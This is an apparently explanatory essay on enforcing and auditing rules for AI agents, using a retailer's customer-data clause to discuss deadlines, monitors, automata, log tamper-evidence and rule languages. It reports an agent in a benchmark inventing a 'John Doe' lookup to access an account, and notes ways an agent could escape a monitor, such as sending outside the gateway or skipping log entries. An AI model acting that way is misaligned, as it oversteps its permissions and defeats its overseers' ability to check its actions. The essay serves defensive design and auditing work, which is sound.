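Suppose the retailer adopts that wording for when an agent sends customer data without approval. After the courier's email, the support manager mentions the spreadsheet at a Thursday meeting, and nobody does anything else. An auditor can't show that the company broke the rule, because it doesn't specify who should have acted or by when, and the company could still take measures later. The remark at the meeting might also count as a measure. If the company had dismissed the whole support team, the auditor couldn't have called that a breach either, because the rule has no test for "appropriate" and no one to judge it.

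To avoid this, the consequence mapping C needs an entry for every triggered case, with a party, a deadline and a record that would show completion. For the customer-data clause, C might look like this:

| Situation | Response | Who owes it | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send a file without approval | Hold the file and ask the manager | Email tool | Before sending | Tool's log |
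| The manager doesn't answer | Keep holding the file and ask her deputy | Email tool | 4 hours after the first request | Second request in the log |
| A file has gone out | Notify the privacy office, quoting the transfer number | Support lead on duty | 24 hours after sending | Receipt from the privacy office |
| Someone finds that a file went out without approval | Ask the recipient to delete it | Support manager | 2 hours after the finding | The request and any reply |

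Rule writers easily forget cases like the manager's silence, and then what happens to the file depends on the software's default. The table names the support lead on duty because in a team of 12, everyone can assume that a colleague has sent the notice. The evidence also has to show that someone finished the task. A copy in the outbox doesn't show that the notice arrived, because a notice that bounced leaves the same copy. It is easier to check whether someone has filed a report answering four listed questions than whether they have met a duty to "investigate", because nothing marks the end of an investigation.

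A rule can require a decision instead of a particular measure. This gives the flexibility that people reasonably want from vague consequences, since a leak of three postcodes and a leak of three million call for different measures, and no author can list them all. For example, the privacy officer might have one working day to choose from a list of measures, or to choose another and write down why. An auditor can then check that she decided in time.

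### Why a duty needs a deadline

Without its 24-hour limit, the duty to notify the privacy office reads:

> □( send(x) → ◇notify(x) )

Suppose a rule requires a company to notify the privacy office of each transfer but sets no deadline. The company's agent sends a spreadsheet on day 0, and by day 1,000 the privacy office has heard nothing. A monitor can call the duty broken only if no possible continuation of the record would satisfy it, but somebody could still send the notice on day 1,001. The verdict on day 1,000 is therefore "undecided". The same is true on every later day, so no finite record can ever show a breach, although a single notice is enough to show that the company did its duty for a particular transfer.

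With the limit restored, the monitor checks the record 24 hours after the transfer. If the record contains no notice, the verdict is "broken", because any later notice would fall outside the period.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* makes the same argument about *availability*, the requirement that a system never permanently denies anyone a shared resource, such as a printer. No wait, however long, proves a breach, because the system might still grant access at the next moment. But if the requirement sets a maximum wait of 60 seconds, a wait of 61 seconds proves one. The limit makes availability a safety property in the formal sense.

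However, a breach that a monitor can detect isn't always one that it can prevent. The monitors in Schneider's theory have only one power, which is to stop the program. That doesn't stop time, so the user still waits longer than 60 seconds. If the limit is instead a number of steps that the program executes, stopping the program does keep it within the limit:

| Requirement | Can a finite record show a breach? | Can a monitor prevent a breach by stopping the program? |
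|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits for ever | No | No |
| Nobody waits more than 60 seconds | Yes | No |
| Nobody waits more than 60 steps | Yes | Yes |

Even when the limit is counted in steps, a user whose program is stopped never gets the printer. Similarly, in Schneider's electronic commerce example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

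The retailer could set the deadline in steps as well as hours. Its email tool could block an agent's next external transfer until the notice about the previous one has gone out. The 24-hour limit would still be necessary, because without it an agent with nothing more to send would never have to give notice.

The monitor needs a clock to check a limit in hours, because a missed deadline leaves no entry of its own in the log. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds "tick" events, which the monitor can generate itself, to the trace. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a rule framework for AI agents that has no built-in notion of time, so rule writers have to handle timestamps for deadlines by hand. The rule should also specify which clock to use. If the mail server's clock runs three minutes ahead of the privacy office's,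 a notice that is on time by the office's clock can be late by the server's.

### Choosing a response

Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes a middle course between reporting a violation and preventing it. Some monitors let the violation happen and then take remedial action, which may limit the damage without reversing it. A rule author has roughly five options:

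| Response | For the customer-data clause | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop the agent altogether | All its other work stops too |
| Block one action | Refuse the email and give the reason | The agent may try another route |
| Insert an action | Send the notice to the privacy office automatically | Works only for actions that software can and may perform |
| Ask a person | Hold the email until the manager answers | Slow, and she may stop reading the requests |
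| Report afterwards | List the transfer for the auditor | The data has already gone |

AgentSpec, a rule language for AI agents, offers several of these as built-in options.

Halting the program is crude, but it works for every rule that Schneider's monitors can enforce. He also considers letting the monitor notify the program of its error, so that the program can substitute another step and continue. This works for many rules, but not for the limit on waiting that is measured in steps, because once the program has used up the permitted steps, only stopping keeps it within the limit.

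Asking a person for approval is a common choice for irreversible actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls human approval a pragmatic control in high-stakes settings but warns that it raises costs and slows the system down. The person also needs time to react. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates the probability of a coming violation. In driving scenarios, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms. That may be enough time for a driver, but a manager in a meeting wouldn't respond that quickly.

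### Inserting, suppressing and only observing

A monitor that can do more than stop a program can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which read each action a program attempts and can suppress it, so that it has no outside effect, or insert another action on the program's behalf. Using only these two operations, an edit automaton can also let an action through, by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, or halt the program, by suppressing everything from then on.

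Edit automata get their extra power from holding actions back. The automaton signals to the program that each action has succeeded, but queues the actions until the whole sequence complies with the rule. Suppose every session with any actions must eventually include an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this rule, because a session without an audit may still get one later. An edit automaton can hold all the session's actions and release them when the audit takes place.

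The retailer's email tool could handle the duty to notify the privacy office in the same way. It would hold the spreadsheet until the agent or a template had supplied the notice, then send both together, so the office would learn of every transfer well within 24 hours.

Ligatti and colleagues use email to illustrate one limit of this method. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to undo the email. If the agent needs the courier's answer before it can continue, the spreadsheet has to be sent first. Some actions also have a different effect if they happen later, and the monitor can't insert others, for instance because it lacks a secret key. Software could insert the manager's approval by writing "approved" in her name, but that would defeat the purpose of the rule. An agent that receives a false success message may tell a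 customer that the courier has her details, so the email tool should report that the message is on hold.

Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards. It is *sound* if everything it lets through complies with the rule, and *transparent* if it leaves the effect of compliant behaviour unchanged. An email tool that blocks all messages enforces the approval duty soundly but isn't transparent, because it also blocks approved messages.

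Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent, which they call *controllable*, from those it can *only observe*. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of every request, unless it stops first.

A monitor can enforce the login rule by observing failures and the passing of time and refusing logins, even though it can't prevent either the failures or the passing of time. The delivery rule is breached when the deadline passes without a delivery, so the monitor has no action to refuse. It can only detect the breach, unless it can also make the delivery itself.

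*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies these ideas to European privacy law, records that power as well. It labels each event as observable, suppressable or causable, or any combination of these. For the email tool and the customer-data clause, the labels might be:

| Event | Can the tool observe it? | Can it prevent it? | Can it cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
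| The manager approves | Yes, if she uses a ticket | No | No, it can only ask |
| The customer asks for the transfer | Only on logged channels | No | No |
| Someone notifies the privacy office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An hour passes | Yes, with a clock | No | No |
| An employee photographs the customer list | No | No | No |

The tool can therefore enforce both duties, the first by preventing emails and the second by sending the notice. If the notice had to include a person's assessment of the risk, the tool couldn't write it. The second duty would still be checkable, but the tool couldn't enforce it alone.

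The tool can't prevent the photograph. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) proves that a monitor can't enforce a ban on an action it can't suppress. There can also be less obvious gaps inside the system. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. FORGE's guarantees likewise depend on every action passing through the monitor and the monitor observing it correctly.

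### Conflicts between rules

Rules that only forbid things are easy to combine. Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules, because the program may take a step only if every monitor allows it. In the worst case, the monitors block every step, and the program still breaks no rule because it does nothing.

Conflicts arise when a rule demands an action. Suppose the retailer has these two rules:

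- When a customer asks the company to erase her records, the support team must delete them within 30 days.
- When an agent sends customer data without approval, the company must keep all records of the affected customers for a year.

If one of the 40 customers on the courier's spreadsheet asks for erasure, both rules apply, and no response satisfies both. Better software wouldn't resolve the conflict. Ligatti and colleagues prove that no monitor can enforce a rule that every possible execution breaks, because it has no valid output to produce.

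An author can look for conflicts by checking, for each pair of rules, whether both triggers can be true at once and, if so, whether both rules permit at least one common response. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, which she can check in an afternoon if most of the triggers are unrelated. This won't find every conflict, since three rules can conflict even if any two of them are compatible. She can resolve some conflicts by rewriting a response. For example, if the investigation needs only the transfer log, the company can keep that and erase the rest of the customer's records.

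For the remaining conflicts, the policy needs a priority order. Lawyers often prefer a specific rule to a general one, a later rule to an earlier one, and a rule from a higher authority to one from a lower authority. These principles can conflict, as when a later rule is also more general, so a company may do better to state which rule takes priority in each conflicting pair. In XACML, a standard language for access rules, authors must choose how to combine results, for example "deny overrides" or "permit overrides".

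Giving one rule priority over another works like adding an exception to the lower-ranking rule. If the duty to keep records outranks the duty to erase them, the trigger for erasure gains the condition "and no investigation needs the records". The author then has to say whether the 30 days for erasure start when the investigation ends. Otherwise the support team may reasonably conclude that the customer's request has lapsed.

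### Defaults for an unknown trigger

The rule also needs a default for cases in which nobody knows whether the trigger is true. Suppose p is the probability that it is true, a is the cost of responding when the rule didn't apply, and b is the cost of failing to respond when it did. Responding is better on average if:

> p · b > (1 − p) · a, or equivalently p > a / (a + b)

If holding a harmless email costs the retailer £10 and leaking a customer file costs £2,000, the tool should hold any file with more than about a 0.5% chance of containing customer data. These costs are guesses, but even rough ones can show whether the threshold is nearer to 1% or 50%.

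The default can differ between duties in the same rule. A needless notice takes up perhaps a minute of the privacy office's time, so the tool might notify the office about every doubtful file but hold only the more suspicious ones.

### Duties that follow a breach

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that applies because someone has broken another duty. For example, the support manager must ask the courier to delete the spreadsheet only because the agent didn't wait for approval. A policy without such duties gives no guidance after a breach, when people may need it most.

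These duties have caused trouble for logicians since 1963, when the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man whose neighbours need help. With O for "it ought to be that", g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them he is coming", the usual version is:

1. He ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t).
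4. He doesn't go: ¬g.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of "ought", sentences 1 and 2 imply that he ought to tell them, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both. Giving the two conditionals the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If sentence 2 becomes g → O(t), sentence 4 makes it vacuously true. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1.

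A rule engine could make a similar mistake. Suppose the rules require an agent to get approval, and also require that an agent with approval quote the approval number to the recipient. An engine that derives duties from what *should* have happened would require an agent without approval to quote a number that doesn't exist.

A monitor can avoid this by deriving duties only from events in the trace. If found(x) is true when someone logs that transfer x went out without approval, and recall(x) is true when the support manager asks the recipient to delete it, the repair duty is:

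> □( found(x) → ◇≤2h recall(x) )

The duty to get approval and the duty to repair a breach need separate verdicts. If one formula joins them with "and", it becomes false as soon as the agent sends the file without approval, so a company that has the file deleted within an hour gets the same verdict as one that does nothing. The policy should also state that a repair doesn't cancel the breach. Otherwise, a busy manager may come to see requesting deletion as an alternative to getting approval.

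Repairs can fail too. Basin and colleagues consider a rule under which a system that suffers a failure must undo its steps in reverse order before it continues. If the system takes steps 1 and 2 and then fails, it must undo step 2 and then step 1. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur after the system has undone step 2 but before it has undone step 1. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a courier who never answers the deletion request, so the policy should state what the support manager must do next. Many actions, such as sending an email, can't be exactly reversed. For these, the best available remedy is what *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls a *compensating action*, such as warning the affected customers.

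### The verifier tax

Blocking a forbidden action doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task properly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. They ran each of 165 tasks three times with every combination of two fairly small open models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three agent designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

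In the simplest design, the model's tool calls took effect immediately. In the other two, the model also acted as planner and as a verifier that could reject a call and give a reason. Only one of these verifiers had the company's policy rules in its instructions. A separate program then checked each episode for three violations: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using invented identifiers, such as a fake customer number.

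The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. Sah and colleagues call the extra work that verification causes the *verifier tax*. Agents with the policy verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents with the simplest design.

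It would be easy to conclude that blocking ruined the tasks, but the success rates don't support this:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
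| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero without a verifier, and adding one changed it little. The models did poorly at these tasks whether or not anything blocked them. Across the designs with verifiers, agents completed 18.7% of the episodes in which a rejection was the only problem and 21.3% of those without rejections or technical errors.

The most common violation was an invented identifier, which occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes. In one episode, a customer didn't want to share her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. This design had no verifier, but a verifier might not have prevented the violation, because its instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer. An action-by-action block can have a high interception rate and still miss a violation that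 its trigger doesn't cover.

The verifier also had a questionable default. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one so that the episode could continue. This happened in 28 episodes, and only one of them succeeded, so stopping them instead would have lost only one success.

Blocking sometimes worked as intended. When an airline agent tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity, the verifier rejected the call and cited the rule. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely. A consequence that includes the next permitted step, such as "verify the customer's identity, then try again", may therefore work better than a bare refusal.

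Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", the lowest of their four grades, meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The claim depends on one unreplicated study of a single simulated kind of work. In their summary table, Dantas and colleagues say that enforcement reduces the rate of safe completion, which goes further than the study's figures. Sah and colleagues also acknowledge that much larger models may recover differently from a rejection.

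By contrast, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which blocking improved both safety and task success, because the forbidden actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible. In four case studies and two real deployments, FORGE blocked violations while preserving task success.

A company can't determine how blocking affects its own agents by replaying old logs. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, points out that blocking changes what an agent proposes next, so results recorded without blocking may not hold once it is on. The company would have to run the same tasks with the block on and off, and count both the tasks completed and the tasks completed without a breach.

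## What a monitor can decide from a record

A monitor that reads a record event by event must store whatever it needs to judge later events. For many rules this is very little. Schneider describes a policy that lets downloaded programs read files and send messages, but not send a message after reading a file, because the message could contain the file's contents.

The monitor for this policy is an *automaton*, a machine that is always in one of several states and changes state as events arrive. It needs two states and starts in "no file read":

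| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No transition | Stay |

Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, adds up some numbers and tries to send a second message. The automaton stays in "no file read" after the first message. Reading the file moves it to "file read", and the addition changes nothing. The table has no transition for sending a message from "file read", so the automaton rejects the input. The monitor receives each step just before the program takes it, so the monitor can halt the program before the second message is sent.

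The automaton doesn't store which file the program read or how many messages it sent, since the policy depends on neither. Most steps don't change its state, and Schneider notes that a computer can save time by sending the monitor only the steps that do. But a program that corrupts the filter that selects those steps can escape the monitor. A few rules need far more memory. To check that a number always equals the sum of its earlier values, a monitor must store a total that can grow without limit. Schneider doesn't expect real security policies to need much storage.

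### An automaton for the approval duty

For a single transfer x, the approval half of the customer-data clause needs three states. Assume the company has decided that a customer's request lifts the duty to get approval, and that "sends x" covers only customer data going outside:

| Current state | A manager approves x, or the customer asks for it | The agent sends x |
|---|---|---|
| Not cleared | Move to "cleared" | Move to "broken" |
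| Cleared | Stay | Stay |
| Broken | Stay | Stay |

The company could run a copy of this automaton for each transfer, or one automaton that stores a list of cleared transfers. Schneider's monitor for access rights stores a similar list of who may do what to which object, and updates it whenever someone grants or removes a right.

Here is one morning at the retailer, with the verdicts after each event:

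| Time | Event | Cleared, not yet sent | Verdict on this transfer | Verdict on the standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A manager approves transfer 71 | 71 | Kept | Undecided |
| 09:05 | The agent sends 71 | None | Kept | Undecided |
| 09:30 | The agent sends 72, a price list | None | Kept (rule doesn't apply) | Undecided |
| 10:10 | A manager approves transfer 73 | 73 | Kept | Undecided |
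| 10:15 | The agent sends 74, a list of addresses | 73 | Broken | Broken |
| 10:20 | A manager approves transfer 74 | 73 | Broken | Broken |

The monitor gives transfer 71 the verdict "kept" at 09:00, before the agent has sent anything, because no later event can make it an unapproved transfer. If managers could withdraw their approvals, the automaton would need a transition back to "not cleared", and the monitor could not give the verdict until 09:05.

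Software can generate these tables automatically. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) summarises a standard procedure for turning a temporal-logic formula into a monitor. The software builds one automaton that tracks whether the record could still satisfy the formula and another that tracks whether it could still violate it. The monitor runs both together and outputs "kept" if only satisfaction remains possible, "broken" if only violation does, and "undecided" if both do.

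### Safety, co-safety and monitorability

In Bollig's terms, a record is *good* for a rule if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, and *bad* if every continuation violates it. A verdict of good or bad is therefore permanent. Any continuation of a bad record is also bad, which is why the approval at 10:20 could not repair the breach.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats "undecided", unlike the other two verdicts, as the absence of a truth value, and shows why the verdict on a compound rule can't be worked out from the verdicts on its parts. For example, a duty to delete a customer's records within 30 days conflicts with a duty to keep them for a year. On the first day, each duty is undecided, but the two together are already broken. A dashboard that checks each duty separately would show both as undecided for a month.

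Rules fall into classes according to which final verdicts a record can support. A rule is a *safety property* if every violation shows within a finite part of the trace, and a *co-safety property* if every satisfaction shows within a finite part. A rule is *monitorable* if every record has some finite continuation that would produce a final verdict. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some other rules.

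Bollig classifies the basic formulas. The table applies the same definitions to common rule shapes. U means "until", and P U S requires S to happen eventually, but P W S does not.

| Rule | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No agent ever emails a password | □¬P | Safety |
| No customer data leaves before the first security review | ¬P W S | Safety |
| Every transfer has an earlier approval | □(P → ◇⁻S) | Safety |
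| A notice follows every transfer within 24 hours | □(P → ◇≤24h S) | Safety |
| The company holds a drill at some point | ◇S | Co-safety |
| The tool holds a file until the manager answers, and she does answer | P U S | Co-safety |
| The agent always stays in test mode, or the company passes a review at some point | □P ∨ ◇S | Neither, but monitorable |
| A notice follows every transfer, with no deadline | □(P → ◇S) | Not monitorable |

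Without a deadline, the notice duty moves from safety to the bottom row. No record can show a breach, for the reason given earlier, and none can show lasting compliance, because the agent may make another transfer and never report it. Amjad and colleagues use a rule of this form, "every request is eventually acknowledged", as their example of a formula for which a monitor always outputs "undecided".

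Monitorability guarantees only that a final verdict stays possible, so the monitor may never reach one. In a well-run company, the monitor for the password rule could output "undecided" for as long as it runs.

Some rules can be monitored on certain records but not on others. Suppose an agent must start with either a single job, which it has to finish at some point, or a standing job, on which it has to keep reporting forever. If it starts with the single job, the monitor can output "kept" once the job is done. If it starts with the standing job, no later event can settle whether it kept the rule. A record is called *ugly* if no final verdict can be reached from it. Ferrando and Cardoso propose monitors that detect ugly records and stop, which frees memory on machines with little to spare, such as a rover inspecting a nuclear site. An auditor would also want to know whether an undecided case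 could still be decided later.

### Why a standing rule is never finally kept

In the morning's trace, the verdict on the approval rule was "undecided" until it became "broken". It could not have become "kept", because the rule begins with "always" and the next transfer might lack approval, however many approved transfers the record contains. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) makes this point about the simplest formula of this kind, □a, whose monitor has no state with the output "true".

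A company can get a positive verdict on a narrower question. It can judge each transfer separately, as in the table, or limit the rule to a period and ask, for example, whether every transfer in 2026 complied. For the notice duty, that second question stays open until shortly after the year ends, because the notice for a file that leaves at 20:00 on 31 December isn't due until 20:00 on 1 January.

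Knowledge about the system can also let a monitor reach a final verdict on a rule. In Bollig's example, a particular signal guarantees that no error will ever follow, so a monitor that uses this fact can output "true" when the signal appears. Similarly, if the retailer shuts down an agent and deletes its email account, and the agent has no other way to send files, the approval rule is permanently satisfied for that agent. This verdict could be wrong if another way to send files exists.

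### What watching and halting can enforce

Schneider asks which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of a running program and can only halt it. His theorem is that every such policy is a safety property. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees one run. It has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances, so the policy has to be a test that each run passes or fails by itself.
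2. The monitor can't rely on the future. If the run so far is unacceptable but a later step could make it acceptable, the monitor still has to reject it, because the program might stop before taking that step. So once a run has failed the test, every continuation must fail as well.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, because a halt that never comes enforces nothing.

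A policy that meets all three conditions has a finite, irreparable beginning for every violation, which is the definition of a safety property.

The converse of the theorem is false, because the 60-second limit on waiting is a safety property that halting can't enforce. The theorem also depends on what the monitor can do, and edit automata can enforce more. It doesn't limit monitors that only report. Such a monitor can confirm a co-safety property, such as a company having held its drill, even though halting a program can't make a drill happen.

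If a policy lies outside the theorem's limits, a company can enforce a stricter one that implies it. Schneider points out that the stricter policy may also forbid harmless runs or, in the extreme case, every run.

### Leaks that no single trace shows

Some policies fail at the first step of Schneider's argument. His main example is *information flow*, which restricts what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour.

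Suppose two agents order boxes from a supplier after reading a customer's file, and the supplier isn't supposed to learn whether she has complained:

| | She has complained | She has not complained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Orders 40 blue boxes | Orders 40 blue boxes |
| Agent B | Orders 40 blue boxes | Orders 40 red boxes |

A supplier who knows how agent B works can tell from the colour of its orders whether the customer complained, but not from agent A's. If she has complained, both agents read the complaint and order 40 blue boxes, so they leave the same record. A monitor that reads this record can't tell the leak from the harmless order, even if the log is perfect, because the agents differ in what they would have ordered if she had not complained.

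Adding restrictions to a system can also make it leak information. If an agent chooses the box's colour by tossing a coin, all four combinations of complaint and colour can occur, and the colour reveals nothing about whether there was a complaint. If the company then forbids red boxes after a complaint and blue boxes otherwise, the colour reveals whether there was one. Restrictions can't cause a system to violate a safety property in this way, because removing some of its possible runs never creates a violation.

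A rule that an agent must treat customers the same regardless of nationality has a similar structure, because checking it means comparing what the agent did with what it would have done for someone else. Bollig mentions that researchers call requirements that relate several runs *hyperproperties* and have built monitors for some of them. Those monitors must compare more than one run. A company could run an AI agent on the same task several times in a test environment with different customer files, though random variation in the agent's output would make small leaks hard to find.

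The usual alternative is a stricter rule about single runs, such as "No Send after FileRead." Schneider introduces this rule as a way to prevent leaks, and it works because a program that sends nothing after reading a file can't send the file's contents. But it also blocks harmless messages, such as a birthday greeting sent after the program has read a public price list.

### What the record must provide

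So far the monitor has received every relevant event, correctly labelled and in the right order. A company has to arrange this.

Every relevant event must reach the monitor, a requirement known in computer security as *complete mediation*. An agent's own log is weak evidence of this, because the agent may not have logged every action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the agent's log in both directions with a record that the agent doesn't write. For email, this could be the log of a gateway that all external messages must pass through. If the gateway lists 412 deliveries and the agent's log only 409, the auditor has three messages to investigate. If the agent found a route around the gateway, neither log will show it.

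The party being judged must not be able to change the record. Schneider applies this to the monitor too, since a program that could overwrite "file read" with "no file read" would be free to send. For logs, *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes four grades of protection:

| Grade | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries |
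| 2 | Hash-chained: a change to one entry breaks its link with later ones |
| 3 | Signed: an outsider can verify entries without relying on the original system |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file or log entry, which changes if the contents do. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. An operator who controls the whole log could still rewrite it from some point on and recompute every fingerprint. Zhao has the auditor detect this by comparing the chain with a checkpoint, a saved fingerprint that another party holds. Only two of the approaches to agent systems surveyed in *Auditable Agents* keep records that reveal tampering.

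Even strong tamper protection covers only the entries that somebody wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a logging system that makes changes, deletions and reordering detectable, but it lists completeness as a non-goal. If the agent never logs the courier's email, the chain of fingerprints will still be valid.

The record also has to show which events belong together. In the formula, x is the same transfer in approve(x) and send(x), so the log needs something that identifies x in both entries. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The rewritten policy requires an approval that includes the recipient and the hash of the attachment. For one email, the authorisation server logged such an approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged a delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same hash, so the email complied.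 If the agent had added a column to the file after the approval, the hashes would have differed and the approval would not have covered the email.

For a second email in the case, the only confirmation is a click in the agent's chat window, and the authorisation server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim for the whole month, though it doesn't show what the person who clicked had in mind.

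Identities are harder to follow when several agents share a task and each numbers its work differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such trails coherent.

Finally, clocks have to agree closely enough to put events in order. The approval and the delivery in Zhao's case were four seconds apart on two machines. If the clocks could differ by five seconds, the times alone wouldn't show which came first. Automata like those above read events in a single sequence, and *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring Technical Report* (2024) warns that imposing an arbitrary order on events with no known order can produce a wrong verdict. One solution is to have the gateway look up the approval before it delivers a message. The approval must then have come first,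 whatever the timestamps.

### Checking live and checking afterwards

Rules about the past suit a live monitor well. When the agent tries to send transfer 74, the monitor needs only the existing list of cleared transfers to decide whether to block the email. A duty to do something later gives the monitor another open item to track each time the duty applies. After 400 transfers in a day, the monitor may be tracking 400 deadlines for the privacy office's notices.

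The notice duty can also be written as a condition on the past, requiring that at every moment, each transfer more than 24 hours old already has its notice. Bollig proves that rules which combine "always" with a condition about the past are monitorable even when they include time limits. The monitor still needs the countdowns, but its decisions never depend on future events.

Abate and colleagues point out that by the time a monitor detects that a physical system is about to violate its specification, the system may already be in a state from which no action can prevent the violation. In their solution, software simulates the main controller's proposed inputs before each step and accepts them only if they lead back to conditions in which a simpler backup controller is known to be safe. An email tool rarely needs this kind of simulation, because a message on hold does no damage.

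By the time an auditor checks the record months later, all the deadlines have passed and late entries have arrived. She can also compare the agent's log with the gateway's. But she can't prevent anything, and she depends on what people chose to record at the time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that an agent's audit record should include the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved, the operation, the outcome of the policy check and a tamper-evident timestamp. The guidance also recommends writing the entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it when the task ends.

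### What a missing entry does to the verdict

Entries go missing without anybody hiding them. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) lists networks that drop messages, real-time systems that skip monitoring to meet their schedules, and websites that suppress it to stay fast. The effect on a verdict depends on which entry is missing. These are the errors that a monitor makes if it treats an incomplete log as complete:

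| Missing entry | What really happened | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a file | Nobody had approved it | No breach |
| A manager approved a transfer | The transfer complied | Broken |
| The customer asked for a transfer | The transfer complied | Broken |
| The privacy office received a notice | The duty was met | Broken |
| An agent emailed a password | The ban was broken | No breach |

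A monitor can find that someone broke a ban from the single entry that shows it. If the log contains an email with a password in it, the breach stands even if half the other entries are missing. Zhao accepts a finding that an approval is absent only if the record that should hold the approval is complete for the relevant period. A finding of no breach requires the most evidence, both a complete record of what the agent sent and evidence that each transfer complied.

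*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that a live monitor sometimes has to answer "unknown". Suppose no customer's address may go to more than one courier on the same day, and two agents keep separate logs. By 18:00 the monitor has an entry showing that one agent sent Mrs Khan's address to a courier, and nothing from the other agent. The other agent may have sent nothing, or it may have sent her address to a second courier and the entry was lost. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it must report "kept" or "broken" at 18:00, it will be wrong in one of them. So when evidence can be lost, no monitor can always decide, always meet its deadline and never give a false verdict.

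Numbered entries reduce the uncertainty because they make gaps visible. But a lost final entry leaves no gap, so Kekatos and colleagues have each agent regularly report the highest number it has used and the time. Each agent needs to send only one short message per period, however many events occur. The monitor can then report "no violation" up to the latest time for which it holds every entry from every agent. If an agent's report doesn't arrive, a timeout marks its record as unavailable, and the verdict on anything that depends on that record becomes "unknown".

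They tested the method on a simulated fault campaign with a swarm of surveillance robots whose plans came from a language model.

 Their protocol never reported a clean result while hiding a violation, whereas a coordinator that simply used whatever arrived did so three times.

The numbering works only if agents number their events honestly. An agent that sends a file without logging it or using up a number leaves no gap, so its next report will look complete. Kekatos and colleagues say that catching this requires an independent witness, which for the retailer would be the mail gateway.

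Sometimes the evidence cannot be recovered. In Zhao's case, a third email has no identifier linking it to an approval, and the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The email may or may not have had a valid approval. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record in her report.

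## Rule languages for AI agents

A company that wants to monitor its own agents must write its rules in a form that software can run. Since 2025, several research groups have published languages for such rules. All can express triggers, but they differ in who defines the predicates, how much of the trace a rule can use, and what happens after a breach.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule an event, a list of conditions to check and a response to enforce. Their first example is an agent that can make bank transfers. Its user often sends money to his son Bob, but the agent might one day pay a different Bob, so the rule asks for confirmation when the recipient isn't a family member:

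```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

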